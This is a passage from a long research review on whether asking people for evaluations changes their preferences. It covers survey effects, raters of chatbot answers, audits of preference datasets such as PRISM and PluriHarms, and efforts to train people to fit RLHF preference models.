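Most of these trials asked people what they planned or expected to do, whereas raters judge things. Wood and colleagues left out studies in which companies asked customers to judge their service. One of those studies, *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002), describes a field experiment in which a financial services company measured its customers' satisfaction. The measurement changed what customers bought, how many of the company's products they used, how likely they were to leave and how much profit they brought in. These effects grew for months and were still present a year later.

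Dholakia and Morwitz later wrote that surveyed customers were more than three times as likely as the others to have opened new accounts and less than half as likely to have left, according to *How customer surveys can affect customer purchase behaviors*, an article by the vendor Genroe. Tripling the share of people who open an account corresponds to a $d$ of at least 0.6, far more than the average in the health trials. Some of the difference between the two groups of customers could reflect which customers agree to take a survey, unless the surveyed group also included those who refused.

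The effect's growth over time is hard to explain if the survey was only a reminder, because a reminder's effect should fade. Feldman and Lynch's theory fits better, since a customer who opens an account because she has said she is satisfied then has another reason to think well of the bank. But she may also have liked the bank more because she took the survey as a sign that it cares about her. A third group that received a friendly call with no questions would help to distinguish these two explanations.

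*Understanding the effects of post service experience surveys on delay and acceleration* reports that car-service customers who took part in a company's survey delayed their next visit but came back sooner for later ones. Measuring only the first visit after the survey would have suggested that surveys drive customers away.

### Knowing that a verdict is due

Raters know before they read an answer that they will have to judge it, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe usually just reads the recipe. In *In search of negative customer feedback*, Ofir and Simonson (2001) tested the effect of this expectation by telling some customers in advance that they would have to evaluate a service. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* reports that among 100 customers of a software service center, those who had not been told rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and those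 who had been told rated it at 3.7. Expecting to evaluate led to lower ratings in nearly 90% of about 20 studies.

Customers who were told in advance that they would rate a service were also less willing to buy or recommend it. Their ratings fell whether the service was good or bad, even when Ofir and Simonson told them to consider the positive aspects as well as the negative ones. This suggests that the drop wasn't just a result of customers paying more attention and rating more accurately. The main exception was people who had expected little from the start.

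In later experiments, Ofir, Simonson and Yoon (*Customer Compliance with Presumed Market Research Goals*, 2007) found that people told beforehand that they will be asked for an evaluation assume the researchers want to know what needs improving, and deliberately look for faults. When the researchers gave people something else to think about during the experience, most of the extra negativity disappeared. This suggests that people take on a temporary role more than they undergo a lasting change in taste, though the studies did not test whether they stayed harsher afterward.

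If raters behave the same way, their comparisons could differ from users' own. Suppose answer A has five good points and two faults, and a more cautious answer B has three good points and one fault. A user who gives faults and merits equal weight scores them 3 and 2 and prefers A. A rater who counts each fault three times scores them −1 and 0 and prefers B. The rater gives both answers lower scores, as in Ofir and Simonson's studies, but also reverses their order. A reward model trained on many such judgments would give higher scores to answers with fewer faults than to answers with more good points.

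### Choices that will train an AI

A rater may also choose differently because she knows what the choice is for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often turn down offers they find insulting, even though they would earn more by accepting any amount above zero.

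In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half of them supposedly from other people and half from an AI. A random 110 learned that their responses would train an AI that they would play against in a later session. They saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 played the same game without training an AI.

People who thought they were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $1 to $3, than people who did not, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. The training group may have acted out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. But in a second experiment, people who thought they were training the AI also rejected more unfair offers when only strangers would receive offers from the trained AI.

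Treiman and colleagues correctly describe this as giving up money to make AI fair, but the sums were tiny. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The average cost was under a cent. People might be less willing to teach the AI this way if each refusal cost them a dollar.

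Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU, the researchers' university. They also invited participants back to play again and told them that their choices would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time still rejected more unfair offers than those who hadn't.

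The two sessions call for different interpretations. In the first, people had a reason to reject a $2 offer regardless of how much they minded it, because they wanted the AI to learn that such offers are wrong. They may have cared about fairness no more than everyone else did. They were stating a view about how an AI should behave. A rater does something similar when she picks the answer she thinks a chatbot should give other people, even if she would rather have received the other one herself. A developer may well want to know both her view and her own preference, but the label records only which answer she picked.

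The behavior continued in the second session, even though that reason no longer applied. Treiman and colleagues call it a habit. It could also be a changed preference, if people came to resent stingy offers more after a session of punishing them. Or people may have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent. One way to tell would be to have the same people make the offers in a new game. A stronger taste for fairness should make them offer more, while a habit of pressing "reject" wouldn't affect their offers. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reported that Treiman had started follow-up experiments on people's motives and strategies when they train AI.

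If the shift carries over, it matters for AI developers who treat ordinary use as a source of more natural feedback. Someone who rates answers at work could still choose like a teacher when using a chatbot at home.

### Questions that come before the answer

AI assistants, too, now often ask users what they want before making a recommendation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect the way people treat the recommendation. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a car or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences in each task, while the other half went straight to the recommendation.

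Each person saw three recommendations. Every recommendation had three parts, and the task set a requirement for each part. One recommendation met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In a task about buying a smart lock, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself. It would then suggest a lock that she could install herself but that would take two weeks to arrive, when the task required installation within one week.

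| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, ones with an error | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its work, though they did not say they trusted it more. They were also more likely to accept its work when the error was in a part it had asked about (60%) than when the error was in the part it hadn't (43%).

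People who were not asked questions accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and for people who were asked, the difference was 24 points. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations of both kinds, without making them much worse at telling good ones from bad ones.

These results show a change in how closely people scrutinized the assistant's recommendations. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the questions also changed what people wanted from a lock or a car. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because the assistant used people's replies. The group that answered questions got recommendations that suited them better and made fewer requests based on personal preference (11% of recommendations, compared with 19%), so some of their extra acceptance was reasonable. Researchers could separate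 the effect of being asked from the effect of better recommendations by adding a group whose replies the assistant ignored.

Older studies suggest that using people's answers matters. Ofir and Simonson, in *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience*, found that asking shoppers what they expected could lower their later opinion of the visit. They questioned customers entering a supermarket and again as they left, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Expectations Effect*. The supermarket could not adapt to shoppers' answers, whereas Zheng and colleagues' assistant adapted within seconds, and its users were more satisfied.

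A developer who counts unchanged answers as a sign of approval should therefore be careful when comparing an assistant that asks questions with one that doesn't. The one that asks may score higher partly because its users check less.

### The trial that would settle it for raters

None of these trials compares the tastes of people who have done a preference-labeling job with those of similar people who haven't. Trials of tools that teach users while asking for their preferences can't substitute for that comparison, because those tools are designed to change what people want.

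Such a trial would be simple to design. A company hiring raters could accept more applicants than it needs, start a random half at once and put the rest on a waiting list. A few weeks later, it could give everyone free use of a chatbot that offers both a gentle and a blunt style, and record which one they use at home. This would measure the waiting list's preferences without asking about them. If the raters used the style they had rewarded at work more than the people on the waiting list did, the job would have changed at least their behavior.

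Raters also read far more chatbot answers than other people do, and that alone might change what they like. A third group could read the same answers for the same pay, but check them for spelling mistakes instead of rating them. If this group's choices matched those of the raters, any change in the raters' preferences would be due to reading the answers rather than judging them.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual statistical standard, each group needs about $15.7/d^2$ people. That is around 120 people per group for an effect as large as the one in Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, 270 for Wood and colleagues' average, and 4,400 for Miles and colleagues' average. A trial that split 6,400 people, the number of raters behind HelpSteer3-Preference, into two equal groups could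 detect an effect of about 0.07.

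## Audits of existing preference data

In an audit, researchers reanalyze labels that people have already given, so it is quicker than a trial with a waiting list, which would take months. They look for raters who contradict themselves, or they collect a second set of labels on the same answers and compare the two.

Ghafouri and colleagues audited two public datasets to find out whether the scores in them reflect preferences at all. They sorted responses into four types by how much each reveals about the rater's values.

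| Type | What lies behind the score | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a task that demands an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading, a slip or confusion about the scale | Fix the task or screen the raters |
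| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it |

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100, without guidelines on what makes an answer good. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. These harm ratings don't directly show which answers people prefer, though safety teams rely on similar judgments.

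To find cases in which one person had judged nearly the same thing twice, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 for identical prompts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ghafouri and colleagues required a score of at least 0.9 in PRISM. They lowered the minimum to 0.7 in PluriHarms because nobody there rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

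By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite offer of help, written in reply to "Hello". Another rated the harm of two requests for help with running a nuclear reactor unsafely, worded in different technical language, at 100 and 0.

### Different scores for different things

Many of the 240 PluriHarms cases are not contradictions. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic version of a cruel scene. In about 106 cases, the rule counted the rater as inconsistent for scoring the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

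A closer analysis in the same paper avoids the problem. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, raters' scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of observations. For the other four pairs, raters put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 8% of observations. Together these are 78 of the 673 observations, or 12%, which is a better estimate than 36%.

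The PRISM count has a similar weakness. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65 of those. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, the rater may have liked one answer more.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, close to the 55% they found in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that up to four chatbots answered each person's opening prompt. The 7,978 conversations they analyzed would produce more than 40,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, nearly as many as the larger pool contains. Most of the conflicting scores in that pool are therefore probably cases of people preferring one chatbot's answer to another's.

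### Sorting 44 contradictions

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. They judged each pair on its kind of content, how good the answer was, how far apart the scores were, whether sensible criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, then assigned the pair to a type.

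| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the cases, but that share doesn't apply to ratings in general, or even to repeated ratings, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked cases where the scores disagreed. They acknowledge that this rules out an estimate of how common each type is. The 25 are under 4% of the 683 candidate pairs, but that isn't a prevalence either, since many of those pairs were not exact repeats.

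Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude partly because they couldn't think of a reason to have a preference about it, so greetings were bound to be classified that way. This weakens their claim that the strong link between content and type is evidence that the types are meaningful. The table also fits poorly with the paper's argument that the problem is worst for judgments about values, since all 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or facts and none came from the four cases about values.

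A repeated greeting is also a weaker test than it seems, because PRISM participants apparently used the scale to separate the answers in front of them. They scored an opening answer alongside up to three others, and Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation was typically 52 points. Parducci's model of judgment would predict that a polite "Hi there!" might get 100 next to three clumsy greetings and 10 next to three charming ones. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM's scores as ratings of whole conversations, so the scores may also reflect what else happened in each one.

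Some of the 44 pairs may have been scored on the same occasion. After the opening turn, participants scored two answers generated by the same chatbot, and a chatbot sometimes writes the same thing twice. In one published example, the person had thanked the chatbot for its advice, and the reply referred to tips on investing money. That exchange is unlikely to have occurred word for word in two separate conversations, so the two copies were probably on the screen together. One got 100 and the other got 50. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some raters may have moved it for one copy and ignored the other, in which case the difference in scores would be an artifact of the task and wouldn't show whether a preference lasts.

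### Wording effects and ordinary wavering

The equivalent prompts in PluriHarms provide better evidence that wording matters, at least in one case. The 91 people who rated the two reactor requests gave them average harm scores of 80 and 65, and 24% of these raters scored the two more than 30 points apart. The difference in averages suggests an instrument effect. Raters without technical training may have found one version more alarming, or taken the other for an ordinary engineering question.

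By contrast, two requests about how security researchers look for flaws in an app had average scores of 48 and 49, even though 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some raters found the first wording more harmful and about as many found the second more harmful, so the differences canceled out. The wording may have affected people differently, or their scores might have varied just as much if they had seen the same wording twice. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so there is no baseline for telling which explanation is right.

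A developer who averages many raters' scores would get almost the same result from either version of the app request, but different results from the two reactor requests. Seven pairs, chosen by similarity and judged by a single researcher, are not enough to tell which situation is more common.

### Consistent raters or strict ones

A developer might give a request the safety label "harmful" if most raters score its harm above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, under this rule, removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the label for 18.6% of the requests.

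For this analysis they measured consistency in a new way. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five requests, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance in a random set of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

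A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores for one type of request, such as privacy requests, vary as much as her scores for requests picked at random. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

This ratio can penalize good judgment. Asking how a school records grades and asking for a pupil's personal details both concern privacy, and a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who gives every privacy request a 90 would have a perfect ratio of zero. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation and differences between raters for only 11%, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider mix of mild and dangerous requests.

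Raters with lower ratios also gave higher harm scores. The more consistent half scored requests 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more permissive, so its effects won't average out. But the scale stops at 100, so strict raters have less room to vary.

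Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for only part of this. Suppose a lenient rater gives the five requests in a dangerous theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the five in a mild theme 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. A strict rater scores every request 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. Her scores are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100 for the dangerous theme and 30 to 50 for the mild one. The lenient rater's average ratio is 0.14 and the strict rater's is 0.08, so the strict rater appears much more consistent, although neither changed any judgment. We don't know how much of the −0.65 comes from the ceiling, but a measure based on exact repeats of mid-scale items would largely avoid the problem.

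This matters for the 18.6%. If the "consistent" raters are mainly strict ones, removing the others changes whose standards count without removing any noise. It also raises the average score, which moves some requests from borderline to harmful.

Small panels also make labels unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters per request. Labels flipped for 17 requests when they drew only on the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only on the less consistent half. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time, even if no individual changes her mind. An audit therefore needs to compare the effect of filtering raters by consistency with that of removing a random half.

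### Inattention and noise

Careless raters would be a simpler explanation for the contradictions than missing preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions also occurred among raters who had passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently, and that the contradictions varied with wording and content, which careless clicking wouldn't explain. The point about attention checks is stronger than the one about content, because a conscientious person may well read an answer about a disputed political question closely but click through a greeting, and could still have real preferences about everything else.

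Other critics say that developers can already handle inconsistent raters. They can extend the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise level for each rater, so that an erratic rater's choices count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that a developer can't tell from a noise level what to do next. Suppose two raters each repeat their choices 60% of the time. One has no view, while the other prefers gentle answers when the user sounds upset and blunt ones otherwise, but the dataset doesn't record the user's mood. The model would treat both raters as equally noisy, although the second rater's choices would be very informative if the developer recorded the mood.

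That argument holds up well. They also reply that standard noise models can't handle errors that all lean toward permissive scores, but this reply depends on the correlation that the ceiling may have inflated.

They also answer the complaint that checks cost too much. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Twenty repeats are enough to identify a rater who answers at random on a long scale, but not much more. If a rater gives the same answer 80% of the time, a 20-item estimate of that rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

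In the paper's abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues write that raters' responses often don't reflect genuine preferences. In another abstract, which the conference lists under a different title, they write only that the assumption that responses reflect genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". The evidence from the two datasets supports the milder claim.

### The same answers in a different format

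Audits can also test whether asking in a different way changes which answer wins. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had online workers judge 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Thirteen workers scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 7, and another 13 picked the better answer in each pair or called a tie. The researchers then worked out which answer in each pair had scored higher.

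| Scores compared with direct choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time, but most of these disagreements come from ties. A seven-point scale produces many ties because two decent answers will often both get a 6. Disagreement is more serious when the methods pick opposite winners. Both methods picked a winner in about 42% of pairs, and they picked different ones in a third of those. Overall agreement was about 40%, only a little better than the 33% expected by chance given how often each method gave each verdict.

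Different people did the two tasks, so some of the disagreement is between people rather than formats. But in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the same students did both tasks, and the two methods still gave opposite winners in 12% of cases. Differences between people therefore don't seem to be the main reason for reversals, although the two studies used different answers and raters.

In a further test, Bansal and colleagues showed both answers together and asked for a score from 1 to 7 for each. The verdicts disagreed with those from separate scores 58% of the time, even though the scale was the same. Part of the difference may come from seeing the answers side by side, which would fit Lee and Holyoak's finding that comparing two snacks temporarily increases the gap in how much people value them. Some of the 58% is ordinary noise, but Bansal and colleagues don't report how often two rounds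 of separate scoring would have disagreed.

The format also affected which chatbot looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's scores for individual answers and another on the same AI model's choices between answers, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers directly with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately instead, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for scores, so the clear advantage of training on choices disappeared.

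Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether the same items cause disagreement in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item.

With only two raters per item, though, the overlap would be low even if some items were more divisive than others, because two people can agree on a divisive item by chance. To show that the format was responsible, the researchers would need a second pair of students to label the items in the same format. Until then, the result is mainly a warning to developers who discard items on which raters disagree, because a different format, or just two different raters, might have led them to discard other items.

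### Preferences a dataset cannot record

If a chatbot writes only gentle answers, comparing them can't reveal that a rater likes blunt ones. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a dataset's "measurable preferences", the ways the paired answers differ, from its "expressed preferences", the differences that predict which answer raters pick.

They convert each answer into a list of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the result with about four features out of a possible 32. A language model then puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Up to this point the method needs no labels, so a developer could check what a dataset can measure before paying any raters. A final step estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning:

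$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are their weights. The constant $\alpha$ measures any general lean toward A.

PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single chatbot for four answers with "diverse values", and those differed more in substance, such as whether they raised social justice or the environment. People in PRISM could therefore seem to care most about tone and refusals partly because the answers they chose between differed in little else.

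Movva and colleagues also found opposite preferences for the same feature in different datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, but less likely to win in a dataset from Anthropic. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while Anthropic's raters preferred refusals to answers that helped with violent or illegal requests. The datasets differ in their people, prompts, instructions and answers, so we can't tell from the audit which of these reversed the preference.

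Even a strong expressed preference may be misread. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. The raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant advice, but a reward model could learn to give lower scores to environmental advice in general.

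### Stated priorities and rewarded answers

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, safe, creative and so on. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 of the participants later gave to 29,347 answers.

Length, which wasn't in the survey, had the strongest link with scores. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for the chatbot, position on the screen and the other measured features. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.1 points per standard deviation, and phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

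Participants who gave an attribute higher priority did not clearly reward more strongly the text feature that Chen and colleagues used to represent it, such as a count of cautious phrases for safety. On average, the feature's effect was 0.09 points larger for each standard deviation increase in priority (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). This result alone doesn't establish that people don't know what they want or don't act on it.

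But the result depended on the measure. Chen and colleagues also measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the chatbot that wrote the answer. By this measure, people who gave an attribute higher priority tended to favor chatbots that others saw as strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points and statistically clear. Much of the apparent gap between what people said and what they rewarded may therefore come from crude text measures.

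Specific requests were more informative about length. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their scores. To learn how long answers should be, developers would probably do better to ask about length than about broad virtues.

Chen and colleagues could also check for one instrument effect, because PRISM had randomized the order of the survey items. An item's position shifted the importance ratings of these broad priorities by at most 1.4 points out of 100, with no significant effect overall.

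Their analysis also shows that stable tastes can look unstable when there is little data on each person. They estimated how much each person rewarded each measured feature, including length, in one random half of that person's conversations and again in the other half. The correlation between the two estimates averaged only about 0.02 across all the features. A separate statistical model nevertheless indicated that people differed consistently in their taste for length. When the researchers simulated people with stable differences of that size, the two estimates for length correlated at just 0.04, because a typical participant had only six conversations.

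### Looking for change in old labels

An audit could at least test whether contradictions grow as people rate more. Suppose each score contains random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each rating task moves the person's liking a little, in a random direction, with standard deviation $\tau$. If she scores the same answer twice with $k$ rating tasks in between, the average squared difference between the two scores is

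$$2\sigma^2 + k\tau^2$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and $\tau = 2$, the typical gap is about 15 points after five tasks and 24 after a hundred. If rating doesn't change her liking, the gap stays at 14 no matter how many tasks she does. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't break down their 44 cases this way, and if many of the pairs were on the screen together, too few would remain for the test.

Even a growing gap wouldn't show that being asked had caused the change. Raters also get tired, learn how to use the scale and read hundreds of answers, any of which could make their later scores differ from their earlier ones. An audit also has no comparison group. Chen and colleagues mention a follow-up that contacted 530 PRISM participants again after two years. If one of them now prefers blunter answers, she may have started to prefer them while scoring chatbots in 2023, or while using one at work every day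 since.

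## Trials of methods that shape preferences on purpose

Auditors look for a question's influence on the answer in order to remove it, while other researchers accept that influence and try to shape the answer well.

This approach grew out of surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a lake. In 1989, a US appeals court gave such surveys equal standing with evidence from people's actual spending in claims over environmental damage, so the answers could affect what a polluter owed. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people care strongly about such resources but have no dollar value for them in mind. In a study they cited, people rated how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, but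 both groups gave nearly the same multiples. An alcohol-related death was rated at 0.91 times the larger standard and 0.89 times the smaller one, which makes it worth either $910,000 or $8,900. As with Ariely and colleagues' keyboards and trackballs, people ranked things consistently, but the dollar amounts depended on the question.

If people have no dollar value in mind, a survey can't be judged by how closely it matches one, so Gregory and colleagues proposed judging it by its procedure. In a good survey, researchers find out which aspects of a lake matter to people and ask them to consider those before giving a total dollar value. They also leave out anything irrelevant to the survey's purpose. Gregory and colleagues suspected, for example, that blame for a chemical spill affects how much people would pay to repair the damage, though legally it has no bearing on what the habitat is worth.

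Some researchers wanted survey designers to work as architects, who help build preferences, instead of archaeologists, who uncover them. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, used the same comparison and called for a "building code" for preferences, with rules that depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A survey meant to forecast a public vote, for example, should include anything that will sway voters, even blame. A developer who wants to predict which chatbot answer a hurried user will click needs raters who read as quickly as users do. The developer might prefer raters who have first learned how each style affects people when deciding how a chatbot ought to deliver bad news. One set of ratings is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

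There is little evidence on how well such a code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people practice a more deliberate way of weighing options on a familiar decision before using it on the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats tried it. Their answers appeared free of the prominence effect that Slovic described in choices about road safety, in which people give extra weight to the most important attribute. A trial with two people shows little more than that the procedure is workable.

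### Training people to fit the formula

An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons relies on an assumption about how people make them. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm can learn the wrong values. Researchers usually look for a better assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to choose in the way the algorithm assumes.

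Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. They lost one point for each move, or two on brick. They gained a point for a coin and lost one for a roadblock. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the trip. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long.

The researchers wanted people to judge the routes in one of two ways. The partial-return model assumes people prefer the route that earned more points along the way. The regret model assumes they prefer the route with less regret, which in this game is how much the driver's best possible final score dropped between the start and end of the route.

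Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with two routes, one that earns more points and one that reflects better driving. Suppose, for example, that a van starts five moves from its destination and one coin lies three moves away in the opposite direction. Route A fetches the coin, and route B goes three moves toward the destination.

| | Route A (coin) | Route B (direct) |
|---|---|---|
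| Points so far | −2 | −3 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Both models use the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, but they put different quantities into it:

$$P_{\text{partial return}}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(S_A - S_B)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(R_B - R_A)$$

Here $S$ is the number of points so far and $R$ is the regret. The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will pick route A, and the regret model predicts that fewer than 1% will.

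The researchers tried three ways of influencing people, each with a control group:

- **Showing the numbers.** They displayed each route's points or its regret during the comparisons, without telling people to use the figures.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate the points so far or the best possible final score, corrected them on practice pairs, and then asked which route had the higher figure. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
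- **Rewording the question.** They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

The table gives the share of choices that matched the model the researchers were aiming for.

| Method | People per group | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
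|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | About 40 | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

Showing people the numbers and training them both worked, whether the model was partial return (the points earned) or regret. Only the training in partial return carried over to a new game, which had a spaceship and different point values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and the people trained to do it did report more trouble concentrating. But the control groups already judged by regret more than by points, so training in regret also had less room to make a difference.

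The effect of rewording is uncertain. The statistical tests treated every choice as independent, although nine people made about 50 choices each. If choices by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the margin of error on the ten-point rise for partial return would be about 12 points. The 22-point rise from training would still exceed its margin of error after the same correction.

In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, neither reworded question clearly moved people toward its intended model. The researchers wrote one of the questions, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to promote a third model based on how well the van ends up, but it moved answers toward the regret model.

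Training people to agree more closely with a model didn't always lead to better driving either. The researchers used people's choices to estimate the value of each event in the game, and worked out how a van would drive to score highest under those values. Training in regret led to good driving more often, but training in partial return led to poor driving, probably because most pairs contained routes of equal length. Adding a bonus to every move would raise both totals in such a pair equally, so people's choices couldn't show the algorithm whether moving gains or loses points. If moving gains points, a van can keep scoring by never arriving. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the destination early.

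### Did only the answers change?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function, which is the value a person puts on each outcome, such as getting a coin or reaching a destination. If they are right, they produced an instrument effect on purpose.

Choices between routes can't establish this. Someone may pick route A because she counts only the points so far, or because she judges by the final score and thinks a coin is worth more than six points.

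To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need another measure of what people value. They could ask how many extra moves a coin is worth, before and after the training. They could remove the numbers, ask everyone which path they prefer, and see whether the groups still differ. Or they could let people drive freely and see whether those who had learned to judge paths by the points earned so far now went after coins.

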